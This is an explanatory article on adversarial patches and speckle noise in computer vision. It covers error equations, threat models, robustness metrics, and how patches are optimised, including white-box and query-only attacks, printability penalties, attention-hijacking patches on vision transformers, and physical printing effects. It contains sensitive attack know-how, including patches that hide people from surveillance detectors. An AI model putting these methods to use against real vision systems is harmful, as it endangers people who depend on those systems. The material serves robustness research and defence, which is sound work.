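# Adversarial patches and speckle noise as input errors in computer vision

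## What errors do adversarial patches and speckle noise put into an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label, such as a breed of dog or a type of ship. Engineers train it on a large collection of labelled pictures, and it then usually does well on new pictures that resemble them. Some pictures, though, contain errors before they reach the classifier. An adversarial patch is a bounded region of the image whose pixels an attacker chooses freely so that the classifier gives a wrong output. It may be a printed sticker. Speckle is the random grain that interfering waves leave in radar, ultrasound and laser images. Patches and speckle have different origins, but both change the numbers that the classifier works on, and they are easiest to compare by those changes.

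### From a scene to an array

A digital camera's lens projects the scene onto a grid of sensors that each measure the light falling on them. The sensors cannot tell colours apart, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters. In the usual Bayer pattern, described in *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025), a quarter of the sensors measure red, a quarter blue and half green. Software fills in the two missing colours at each position from neighbouring sensors. According to *FreqAdapt* (2026), white balance then typically adjusts the colours to the light source, gamma correction adjusts the brightness scale to suit human vision, and the software finally rounds each value to 8 bits and compresses the file. Radar and ultrasound machines form their images from echoes, but also produce a grid of numbers.

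A digital image is an array with height $H$, width $W$ and $C$ channels, where $C$ is 3 for colour and 1 for greyscale. Stored values run from 0 (black) to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to between 0 and 1. Here $x$ denotes the whole array and $x_i$ a single number in it. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels and 150,528 numbers. Stored values cannot fall outside the range. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) gives the example of adding 80 to a pixel at 220. Careless code wraps the value round to 44, which darkens the pixel instead of brightening it, while sensible code clamps it at 255. Values changed by an error, whether chosen or random, must also stay within the range.

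### From the array to class scores

A classifier is a function $f$ that turns the array into one score per class. Write $f_k(x)$ for the score of class $k$. The output label is the class with the highest score:

$$\hat{k}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_k f_k(x)$$

The simplest version is linear. It multiplies every number in the image by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, with a separate set of weights for each class. Training adjusts the weights until the right class tends to score highest. A single weighted sum can only separate two classes with a straight boundary, which is often not enough. When Birchfield searched for the best straight line to separate a disk of points from a ring around it, the line he found classified 74.2% of the points correctly. Neural networks overcome this limit by stacking many layers of weighted sums with a nonlinear step in between.

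The first layer of a convolutional neural network (CNN) computes weighted sums over small squares of pixels, often 3 by 3, using the same weights at every position. Each set of weights, called a filter, produces a map of where a local pattern occurs. Later layers apply filters to these maps, often after shrinking them, so a number deep in the network depends on a large region of the image, called its receptive field. CNNs became the dominant approach in computer vision after 2012, when AlexNet won the annual contest on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. The 2015 winner, ResNet, adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, which keeps the training signal from fading in very deep networks. Researchers still use versions of ResNet, which have the number of layers in their names, as standard models for testing robustness.

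*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which first cuts an image into square tiles. (The transformer literature also calls these "patches", but they are different from adversarial patches.) A 224 by 224 image gives 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns each tile into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the tile's position. In each later layer, self-attention mixes information between tiles, using weights that the network computes from the tiles' contents. A last layer turns one summary vector into class scores. This design matters for adversarial patches because any tile can affect any other from the first layer on, whereas in a CNN the influence of a small region spreads gradually.

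### The two error equations

Let $x$ be the clean image and $x'$ the image that reaches the classifier. A patch gives

$$x' = (1 - m) * x + m * p$$

where $*$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask $m$ has the height and width of the image, with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 outside, and it acts on all channels alike. The array $p$ holds the attacker's pixel values. It has the size of the full image, though only the part under the mask counts. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, a defence against patches, use the same equation with the mask reversed, so their zeros mark the patch.

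Subtracting $x$ leaves the error, $m * (p - x)$. It is zero outside the patch, and inside it the attacker can set each pixel to any value between 0 and 1. Earlier attacks on classifiers mostly changed every pixel a little, within a limit such as 4/255, to keep the change invisible. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) dropped that limit and replaced part of the image with a pattern optimised to produce a chosen label. The harm comes mainly from the optimised pattern, rather than from covering something up or showing the classifier a competing object. When they pasted in an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control, it produced the label "toaster" far less often than their optimised patches did.

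Speckle gives

$$x' = x * s$$

where $s$ is an array of random factors, none of them negative, with mean 1 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The physics of the imaging system fixes their distribution. The error is now $x * (s - 1)$, and its standard deviation at pixel $i$ is $\sigma x_i$. A black pixel stays black, and a bright one can move a long way. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, offer a simulated version as one of four extra corruptions, which they keep apart from the 15 in their main test so that developers can check their models on it, and describe it as additive noise that tends to be larger where the pixel is brighter. This is the same model in other words, since $x * s$ equals $x$ plus $x * (s - 1)$.

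On a 224 by 224 image, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels covers 1,024 of 50,176 pixels, or about 2%, and leaves the rest unchanged. In a vision transformer with 16-pixel tiles, the patch fills exactly four tiles if it lines up with the grid and touches up to nine if it does not. Speckle with $\sigma = 0.3$ changes all of the image except the parts that are fully black. The typical error is 0.03 where the brightness is 0.1, which is hard to see, and rises to 0.24 where the brightness is 0.8. If the speckle factors follow a bell curve, about one in five pixels at brightness 0.8 would go above the maximum of 1, and the software has to clamp them.

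### What the attacker may do, and how to count the damage

A speckle model is complete once it specifies a distribution for $s$. A patch has no distribution because an attacker chooses it, so researchers use a threat model, which states what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. In the threat model of Xiang and colleagues, the attacker knows everything about the defence and has full control over the pixels in one square region, which can be anywhere in the image. The defender knows only an upper estimate of the square's size. Without a limit on what the attacker may change, defence would be impossible, since the attacker could replace the whole image with a different photograph.

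The US standards agency, NIST (2025), classifies attacks by how much the attacker knows. It separates white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows a model's architecture but not its weights. White-box access is a strong assumption, which NIST says is made to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. For patches, the usual black-box method is to build the patch on models the attacker owns and hope that it also works on the target. Brown and colleagues tested this by training a patch on four networks and trying it on a fifth.

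Papers differ in how they count three basic measures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly when images have been attacked or corrupted in a stated way. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the intended result, either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular label (a targeted attack).

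Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and only 270 correctly after an untargeted attack on all of them. Its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 27%. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review of attacks that carry over between models, counts every wrong label as a success for the attack, which gives a success rate of 73%. But that count can include images the classifier got wrong before the attack. If we exclude those 100 images and assume the attack corrected none of them, the success rate is 630 out of 900, or 70%. The gap between the two rates grows as clean accuracy falls, so it can be large for a weak classifier on noisy radar images.

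Robust accuracy also depends on who is attacking. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) defines it as the proportion of test inputs that stay correct under a fixed attack, and "fixed" is the important word. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark of training methods, report one model that kept 42% accuracy under a ten-step gradient attack and 0% under a different and better one. A measured figure is therefore an upper bound on what the classifier would keep against the best possible attacker. (Certified accuracy, which rests on proof, bounds it from below.)

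### Why accuracy under random noise says little about an attacker

Written out, the two kinds of robust accuracy differ in one place:

$$A_{\text{speckle}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{s}\, [\hat{k}(x * s) = y]$$

$$A_{\text{patch}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \min_{m,\,p}\, [\hat{k}((1-m) * x + m * p) = y]$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $\mathbb{E}$ means an average, and the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. For speckle, we average over the random factors. For a patch, we take the minimum over every mask and pattern that the threat model allows, so an image counts as misclassified if even one patch succeeds. Both figures are averages over images, so, as *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out, a robust accuracy of 90% gives no information about the samples that are easiest to attack.

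A toy example shows how much adversarial patches and speckle noise can differ. A linear classifier with two classes scores a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, all at brightness 0.5. Each pixel has a weight of +1 or −1, and the label is correct as long as the total score is above zero. The clean image scores 300.

Speckle with $\sigma = 0.3$, independent from pixel to pixel, moves the score by about 0.15 per pixel, up or down at random, so most of the changes cancel. The standard deviation of the total change is 0.15 times the square root of 50,176, which is 33.6. To flip the label, the total change would have to be almost nine standard deviations from its mean. That is too unlikely to occur in any test set, so measured accuracy under speckle is 100%.

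The attacker controls the 32 by 32 square and paints each pixel black where the weight is +1 and white where it is −1. Each pixel then lowers the score by 0.5, so the whole patch lowers it by 512, to −212. Accuracy under attack is 0%. The patch is still a smaller error than the speckle by the usual measure, the square root of the summed squared changes, which is 16 for the patch and about 33.6 for the speckle. The score drops this far because the attacker matches each pixel to its weight, not because of the patch's location or harsh contrast. If the attacker painted the same square black and white by coin flips, the score would typically move by only 16.

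Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved the general version. For a linear classifier on $d$ numbers, a change in a random direction must be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the best-chosen change to flip the label. If the attacker can choose the best change within a random subspace of $n$ dimensions, the factor is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. In the toy case, a random direction requires a change 224 times as long, while confinement to 2% of the image ($n = 1{,}024$) requires one 7 times as long. A square of neighbouring pixels is not a random subspace, and the toy case matches the formula exactly only because all the weights have the same size. The result extends to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundaries do not curve too much, and deep networks followed it closely in the paper's experiments.

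Trained networks can withstand small random noise yet fail under a gradient attack. Zhang and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 with 94.85% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When they added uniform random noise of up to 0.03 to the images it had classified correctly, 97.64% of its predictions stayed correct. A 20-step gradient attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Training on noisy images raised the share of predictions that stayed correct under random noise to 99.12%, but accuracy under attack was still only 0.05%. Training on attacked images raised both. Stronger random noise was also harmful. At a radius of 0.12, the ordinary network kept only 47% of its correct predictions.

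Those attacks altered the whole image faintly, and that noise was not speckle. *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?* (Gu, Tresp and Qin, 2021) is a closer comparison for changes confined to a region. Gu, Tresp and Qin took 224 by 224 ImageNet photographs that both of their models had classified correctly and altered some of the 16 by 16 tiles, using either a white-box attack or ordinary corruptions such as noise, blur and fog at the highest severity.

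| Tiles altered (of 196) | ResNet-50 wrong | DeiT-small (vision transformer) wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 4, by an attacker | 87.2% | 100% |
| 32, by ordinary corruption | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| All 196, by ordinary corruption | 49.8% | 38.9% |

Four tiles cover 2% of the image, the same area as the 32 by 32 patch. Conditions were about as favourable to the attacker as they could be, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each image and no printing or photographing, so a sticker in a street should do less damage. Still, the four chosen tiles did more damage than corrupting the entire picture. The transformer handles random corruption better than the other model but is worse under attack. Gu and colleagues attribute both results to self-attention, which gives little weight to a randomly corrupted tile but can be drawn towards a tile the attacker has designed.

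## How is an adversarial patch made, and why does it work?

For a linear classifier, an attacker can compute the best patch directly from the weights. This does not work for a deep network, because the effect of one pixel depends on the values of the others, so the attacker has to search for a good pattern in small steps. The attacker also does not know what scene a sticker will appear in, or how large and how tilted it will look in the picture. The method that Brown and colleagues published in 2017 deals with both problems, and later attacks have kept most of it.

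### One pattern for many images

The search needs a quantity to increase. Classifiers usually turn their class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes all the values positive and makes them add up to 1:

$$P(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Brown and colleagues choose a target class $k^*$, such as "toaster", and look for the patch that gives it a high probability on average:

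$$\hat{p} = \operatorname{argmax}_p \, \mathbb{E}_{x,\,t,\,l}\, [\log P(k^* \mid A(p, x, l, t))]$$

Here $A$ is the patch application operator. It rotates and resizes the patch $p$ according to the transformation $t$, then pastes it over the image $x$ at location $l$. This is the patch equation again, but the mask's position, angle and size now vary. The average is over training images, transformations and locations, all drawn at random.

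In each round of the search, the computer randomly picks an image, a location, an angle and a size, pastes in the current patch and runs the network. Backpropagation, which is also used to train networks, then computes the gradient, the rate at which the log-probability would change with each patch pixel. Backpropagation works through the pasting step because rotating and resizing only mix the patch's pixels in known proportions. The attacker adjusts each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the log-probability, keeps the network's weights fixed, and starts the next round. Over many rounds, changes that help in one image and hurt in another cancel out, leaving a pattern that works in most images.

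The logarithm focuses the optimization on images where the patch fails. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.02 adds as much to the objective as raising it from 0.5 to 1, so images on which the patch already works contribute little.

Averaging over random transformations is called expectation over transformation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* for attacks that make faint changes to a whole image. They optimised each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs to get a randomly chosen wrong label from the CNN Inception v3, then tested each result under 1,000 random combinations of scaling, rotation, shifting, brightness change and added noise. On average, 96.4% of the transformed copies got the chosen label. They also found that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger change to the image. A patch's pixels can already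 take any value, so making a patch work under a wider range of transformations mainly requires making it larger.

A universal patch is a single pattern optimized for its average effect across all images. This makes it a weaker attack than a patch designed for each image separately, so its success rates understate what an attacker could do with a known photograph.

### Several models, and a disguise

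A pattern can also exploit a quirk of one network and fail on others. To counter this, Brown and colleagues optimised a single patch on several ImageNet classifiers at once. They used five CNNs: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They trained and tested one patch on all five, and others on a single network, and compared these with the black-box patch and the toaster picture. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random positions into 400 random test images. With 400 images, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way when the success rate is near 50%.

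Brown and colleagues plot their results as curves, which Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018) read in *LaVAN* as showing that a white-box patch has to cover about 10% of the image to succeed in about 90% of the tested conditions. On a 224 by 224 image, that is a square about 71 pixels wide. A printed copy of Brown and colleagues' patch also changed VGG16's classification of a table with a banana on it from "banana" to "toaster".

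To disguise a patch, the attacker starts from a harmless design $p_{\text{orig}}$ and adds a constraint:

$$\|p - p_{\text{orig}}\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

No pixel value may then differ from the design by more than $\epsilon$. In their experiments, Brown and colleagues used a softer constraint, minimising the squared distance to a tie-dye pattern while optimising the attack. They also cut the patch to the shape of a peace sign. A squared distance allows large changes in a few places as long as most of the pattern stays close. A disguised patch has to be larger to achieve a similar success rate, covering about 35% of the image by Karmon and colleagues' reading.

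### Smaller patches without the printing requirement

LaVAN, short for "localized and visible adversarial noise", does not require a patch to survive printing, rotation and resizing. Karmon and colleagues attacked Inception v3 with a 42-by-42-pixel square in a 299-by-299 image, about 2% of the area, and placed it near a corner so that it would rarely cover the main object. Their objective differs from Brown's in that it raises the score of the target class while lowering the score of the class the network currently predicts, and it uses the scores from before the softmax, which speeds up the search.

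They first built patches for one image and one location. When pixel values could go outside the range a real image can contain, the network ranked the target class first in 91% of trials. But when they shifted such a patch by a single pixel, the network went back to the original label with high confidence, because the pattern depended on the exact pixels around it.

They then made universal patches for 14 target classes by drawing a random image and location at each step, as Brown and colleagues do. They pasted these patches into the bottom right corner of 100 unseen images. With valid pixel values, the network ranked the target class first in 74.1% of cases, but its confidence reached 90% in only 28.3%. A patch with a fifth of the area of Brown's is therefore enough for a fairly reliable attack if it stays upright at a fixed size and the attacker has the network's weights.

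### Colours a printer can make

Optimised patches tend to contain saturated colours and sharp changes from pixel to pixel, which printers and cameras reproduce badly. Attackers who plan to print therefore add two penalties to the objective, which later work traces to Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, an attack on face recognition with patterned glasses. The non-printability score measures how far the patch's colours are from colours that the printer can produce. A common form is

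$$L_{\text{nps}} = \sum_i \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \|p_i - c\|$$

where $p_i$ is the colour of patch pixel $i$ and $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of printable colours. The score is zero if every pixel has a printable colour. Total variation measures roughness by comparing each pixel with the one below it and the one to its right:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum_{i,j} \sqrt{(p_{i+1,j} - p_{i,j})^2 + (p_{i,j+1} - p_{i,j})^2}$$

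The penalty is 0 for a 32 by 32 patch in a single colour, 31 for one with black and white halves that meet at a vertical edge, and about 1,359 for a black and white chequerboard. It therefore pushes the search towards broad shapes, which are more likely to remain visible in a blurred photograph.

The attacker gives each penalty a weight. If the weights are too high, the patch is smooth and printable but does not change the label. Brown and colleagues used no printability penalty, and suggest this as a possible reason their printed patch worked less well on a phone app.

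### Searching with outputs alone

Without the network's weights, an attacker cannot compute a gradient but can estimate one from the scores the system returns. The attacker adds $M$ different random patterns $\epsilon_i$ to the patch, submits each version and records how well it did as a reward $r_i$. After rescaling the rewards to have mean zero, the attacker updates the patch with

$$p \leftarrow p + \frac{\eta}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i \, \epsilon_i$$

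where $\eta$ sets the step size. Patterns that did better than average pull the patch towards themselves and patterns that did worse push it away. With enough samples, the sum points roughly along the true gradient. The price is $M$ queries for every step.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, combine this estimate with a search for the best location. Their attack, PatchBandit, builds a new patch for each image, starting small and enlarging it only when progress stalls. They tested it on object detectors, which find and label several objects in one picture. They counted an attack as successful if it lowered the confidence of the top class by at least 0.25 and brought it below 0.10. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images for YOLOv5, 89.7% for Faster R-CNN and 59.1% for YOLOS, a detector built on a vision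 transformer.

Some of these figures may be unreliable. The table lists a confidence drop of only 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with a success rule based on a drop of 0.25. The number of queries needed is also unclear, since the paper gives a median of 49 per image in one place and 1,079 for the YOLOv5 baseline in another. The experiments still support the general point that an attacker can build a working patch from scores alone.

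### What changes for object detectors

A patch that targets a classifier has to change only the image's single label, but a detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence. According to *DPatch* (2018), the detector Faster R-CNN evaluates about 20,000 candidate regions per image, and a patch made by Brown's method fails to fool it. DPatch instead optimises the pattern on the detector, so that the detector reports the patch and misses everything else.

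Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that DPatch never clips the patch's values to the valid range, so the attacked images are not valid images. With clipping, DPatch becomes weak. They attribute this to its objective, which rewards a patch that the detector finds but hardly penalises it when the detector also finds the other objects. Instead, they search for the patch that maximises the detector's ordinary training loss. This loss measures the errors in the detector's boxes and labels, so every real object in the image contributes to it.

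Lee and Kolter tested the patches on YOLOv3 with 416 by 416 images, using squares 80 to 120 pixels wide placed anywhere in the image. Detector accuracy is usually reported as mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when the detector finds more of the objects with fewer false alarms. At the confidence threshold normally used for live video, mAP was 40.9% without a patch, 26.8% with a clipped DPatch and 7.2% with Lee and Kolter's patch. The patch did not have to touch the objects it caused the detector to miss.

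Other attacks aim to hide one kind of object. *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019) optimises a patch to hide the person carrying it. It minimises the detector's highest objectness score, which is its confidence that a box contains any object, along with the printability and smoothness penalties. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes a related way to hide objects, which is to minimise the detector's loss against a target output with no detections.

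### Does the patch win because it is the most salient item?

Brown and colleagues attribute their result to how classification tasks work. A photograph may show several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to pick out the most salient item. A patch can be more salient than any real object. Lee and Kolter similarly describe the attacker as placing a "deep net toaster" in the scene, which need not look like a toaster to people.

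The detector experiments support part of this explanation. Brown and colleagues predicted that a detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster and that the patch would not affect the detection of other objects. The failure of classifier patches in *DPatch* fits that prediction. But patches optimised on a detector do suppress distant objects, even though a detector doesn't have to choose a single label. So the one-label format makes the attack easier, but networks are vulnerable to patches even without it.

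For the *ImageNet-Patch* benchmark, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) pasted targeted patches of 50 by 50 pixels into 5,000 images of 224 by 224. On ResNet-18, one of the networks they had optimised the patches on, the true class was among the five highest scores for 88.3% of clean images and 53.5% of patched ones. If a patch only raised its target class to the top, the true class would drop by at most one place and the top-five figure would barely change. So the patch must also lower the true class's score or raise several wrong classes together. Some of the loss probably comes from covering the object, since the patches stayed fairly near the centre.

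Karmon and colleagues question the salience explanation. They used the network's gradients to see which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label, then found the 42 by 42 square with the strongest gradients. For patches with valid pixel values, this square overlapped the patch in about 5% of cases when they summed the gradients, and in under 1% when they took the largest single one. A square picked at random would overlap it in 2 to 3% of cases. The survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (Sharma, Bian and colleagues, 2022) treats the salience claim as refuted.

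That goes too far, because a gradient measures how much the score would respond to a further small change, not how much a region already contributes. In a linear classifier whose weights are all +1 or −1, the gradient has the same size at every pixel, with or without a patch, so a gradient map would be flat even when the patch alone had flipped the label. The test does show that gradient maps are a poor way to locate a patch in a CNN.

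### Local evidence and pooling

Another explanation is based on how a CNN combines local features. For a 224 by 224 image, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces a 7 by 7 grid of features. The network averages the 49 cells and computes the class scores as weighted sums of the averages. Apart from a constant, each class score therefore equals the average of 49 local scores. Suppose that "dog" scores 2 points higher than "toaster" in every cell, and that a patch then takes control of four cells. "Dog" leads by a total of 90 points in the other 45, so "toaster" gets the higher class score if it leads by more than 22.5 points in each of the patch's cells. Natural images rarely produce such large local differences, but the architecture sets no upper limit on them, and an optimiser can search for patterns that produce them.

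If this is right, classes that a network recognises by local texture should be easier to target than classes it recognises by the layout of a whole scene. Karmon and colleagues found such a difference when they pasted patches into pictures of bananas. The average probability of the target class was 0.98 for "baseball" and 0.06 for "volcano". They suggest the same reason, but only as a conjecture, because they tested only 14 target classes.

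Gu and colleagues placed patches all over the image and found that ResNets were most vulnerable near the centre. The centre was still the most effective place when they repeated the test on photographs with the main object in a corner, which suggests that the effect isn't just due to photographers centring their subjects. They think it probably occurs because central pixels affect more of the network's later features than pixels at the edge do.

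### How a patch can attract attention

In vision transformers, the patch's location hardly matters, which suggests that the patch works through self-attention. Each tile produces three vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a tile, the network compares its query with the keys of all the tiles, converts the similarities into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted sum of the values. With 196 tiles and one summary vector, equal similarities would give each a weight of about 0.5%. An attacker who controls one tile also controls its key, and because the softmax is exponential, a key whose similarity is 5.3 above the rest receives half of the weight, and one that is 10 above receives 99%.

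*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) explains why a single key can attract most of the queries. In trained transformers, the queries tend to form one cluster and the keys another. If a patch moves its key towards the query cluster, that key becomes similar to nearly all the queries.

They tested this on DETR, a detector that feeds CNN features into a transformer. One attack ignored the detector's output and only increased the attention paid to the patch in the first transformer layer. On a version of DETR with a ResNet-101 CNN, a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image reduced mAP from 54.4% to 2.1%, while an ordinary attack on the output reduced it to 31.8%. This is good evidence that attention is a cause of the errors and not just a by-product, although the test used only 100 images. The effect was also smaller in other tests. With a ResNet-50 version, the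 attention-only attack reduced mAP from 53.0% to 29.5%.

Gu and colleagues trained the transformer DeiT-small and the CNN ResNet-50 with the same recipe, then attacked one 16 by 16 tile in each image. The attack fooled DeiT-small on 61.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 30.6%. It fooled Mixer, a network that also cuts the image into tiles but has no attention, on 31.4%. Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, did about as well as the CNNs. The Mixer result strongly supports the attention explanation. The Swin result is less certain because the attack did not take Swin's design into account.

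### Resistance or poor transfer?

A low success rate can mean that a network resists patches, or that the attacker optimised the patch on something else. ImageNet-Patch shows how easy the two are to confuse. Pintor and colleagues made ten patches, each for a different target class, by optimising on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together. They randomly shifted the patches and rotated them by up to 22.5 degrees, then tested 127 networks on the resulting 50,000 images. These are some of the networks for which they give detailed figures:

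| Network | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, patched | Target label obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 43.1% |
| SqueezeNet (used to make the patches) | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |

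The patches carried over partly to unseen networks. On each of the 12 unseen networks with detailed figures, they produced their target label less than 11% of the time. However, they still reduced the networks' accuracy, and the target class was among GoogLeNet's top five predictions for 32.6% of images.

Karmon and colleagues attacked the same pre-trained Inception v3 network directly. Their patches covered 2% of the image instead of 5%, yet obtained the target label 74.1% of the time, against 10.6% for Pintor and colleagues' patches. The comparison is not exact, since the target classes differ and Karmon's patches stayed upright in one corner, but a difference this large must come mostly from optimising on the network itself. The 10.6% measures how well patches optimised on three older networks transfer to Inception v3. Pintor and colleagues call their benchmark a quick approximation that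 a direct attack would improve on, but the figure is still relevant to an attacker who cannot obtain or query the target network.

For vision transformers, even a direct attack can be misleading. Gradients reach the patch through the values and through the attention weights. Lovisotto and colleagues found that the part through the weights is typically about 20 times smaller, because the softmax is nearly flat where it already gives almost all the weight to one token. An ordinary gradient attack therefore makes little use of the attention weights. Their attack adds a term that rewards similarity between the queries and the patch's key, measured before the softmax. The next table shows accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a single 16 by 16 patch in the top left corner. Momentum means that each step also follows the direction of earlier steps.

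| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B (vision transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 85.0% |
| Random search using outputs only | 70.8% | 49.8% |
| Ordinary gradient attack | 55.1% | 13.5% |
| Gradient attack with momentum | 49.0% | 3.1% |
| Momentum and attention term | – | 0.1% |

The same transformer still classifies half of the images correctly, or almost none, depending on the attack. The gap between it and ResNet-50 is partly due to the patch's corner position, which favours the CNN. *Patch-Fool* (2022) also found transformers more vulnerable than CNNs to an attack designed for transformers. The patch-only success rate of 0.71% on ViT-B/16 in *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) therefore does not show that the architecture is resistant.

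A peculiarity of transformers helps the defender, because a patch can fail when it isn't exactly aligned with the model's tiles. After Gu and colleagues had optimised a patch for one tile, moving it by a single pixel reduced its success on DeiT-small to 0.3%. Moving it by exactly one tile reduced its success to 8.4% on DeiT-small and 29.2% on the smaller DeiT-tiny. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes this need for exact alignment as a weakness of earlier attacks on transformers, but it is a weakness of patches built for a fixed position. When Gu and colleagues optimised patches at random positions that could straddle several tiles, the patches still fooled DeiT-small on 47.9% of images.

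In *Vision Transformers*, Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025) trained patches on four transformers that they had adapted to tell pictures of people from other pictures. They varied the patches' positions, sizes and angles at random and simulated creases in fabric. The patches made the networks miss between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people. Cools and colleagues present this as transfer from CNNs to transformers, but the method they describe optimises the patches on the transformers, so only the technique carried over. They attribute the lowest miss rate to pre-training on a larger dataset, which is possible, but one network per condition is thin evidence. The patches were also 30 to 60% of the size of the image, and the team did not test a random pattern of the same size, so some of the misses may have happened because the patch hid the person.

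The evidence here on vision-language models, such as CLIP, is more limited. CLIP learns from pairs of images and captions, and other systems reuse its image encoder. Cools and colleagues cite AdvCLIP, a 2023 attack in which a single patch disrupts the tasks built on a CLIP encoder. They name CLIP among the models they set out to study, but they measured only the four image classifiers.

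## Does a patch still work after it is printed and photographed?

Most of the success rates so far come from patches that researchers pasted into image files. A real patch has to be printed, placed on a surface and photographed by a camera that may be far away or off to one side. Each step changes the pattern, and the attacker has little control over it once the patch is up.

### From file to camera

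In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured how much colour one printer loses. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each colour with the one they had requested. The median difference was 14.4 on a scale where anything above about 10 is plainly visible, and the colours came out 46% less vivid on average.

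Limiting a patch to the duller colours that a printer can reproduce does not always weaken it. Shrestha and colleagues optimised two patches with the same settings, except that one could use any digital colour and the other only printable colours. They tested both in simulated aerial images of vehicles. Over three runs each, the printable patch did better against three of six segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. It did worse against another segmentation model, which takes text prompts, and against two of four object detectors. So an attacker who uses only printable colours need not lose much effectiveness. The unrestricted patch carries more risk for the attacker, because the printer has to replace colours it cannot reproduce with the nearest ones available.

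The surface and the light change how the printed colours appear to a camera. The camera records roughly the light falling on the patch multiplied by the fraction the ink reflects, so shade darkens the whole pattern and reduces its contrast. A glossy surface adds a reflection of the lamp or the sun, which can wash out part of the pattern. Cloth also creases, which distorts the pattern's shape.

Distance removes detail. A flat patch of width $S$, facing a camera at distance $d$, has a width in pixels of

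$$w = \frac{f S}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. The camera that Shrestha and colleagues simulate has $f \approx 711$ and takes pictures of 1,280 by 720 pixels. At 1.5 m, a patch 24 cm wide is 114 pixels across and fills about 12,900 pixels, or 1.4% of the picture. At 9 m it is 19 pixels across and fills about 360 pixels, or 0.04%. If the attacker designed the patch as a grid of 256 by 256 cells, each camera pixel averages about 5 cells at 1.5 m and about 180 at 9 m. A fine chequerboard would then look uniformly grey. Many detectors also shrink the picture first. At a picture width of 416 pixels, the distant patch would be only 6 pixels across.

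Coarse patterns survive printing and photographing better than fine ones. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) group the patch's pixels into blocks of a single colour while optimising it. In digital tests on pictures of people, their best patch reduced the average precision of the detector YOLOv2 to 16.3%, compared with 25.0% for an earlier patch without blocks and 92.2% for random noise. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 blocks had little effect, so a pattern can be too coarse. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) found a similar trade-off when they varied the smoothness penalty. Their patch lowered the detector's confidence by 33% with no penalty, 81% with a moderate one and 47% with a very heavy one.

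The apparent width of a flat patch shrinks with the cosine of the viewing angle, to 71% at 45° and half at 60°. Perspective also distorts the patch, mostly at close range. If the 24 cm patch is half a metre from the camera and turned by 60°, its near edge looks about 1.5 times as tall as its far edge. At 3 m the ratio is only 1.07.

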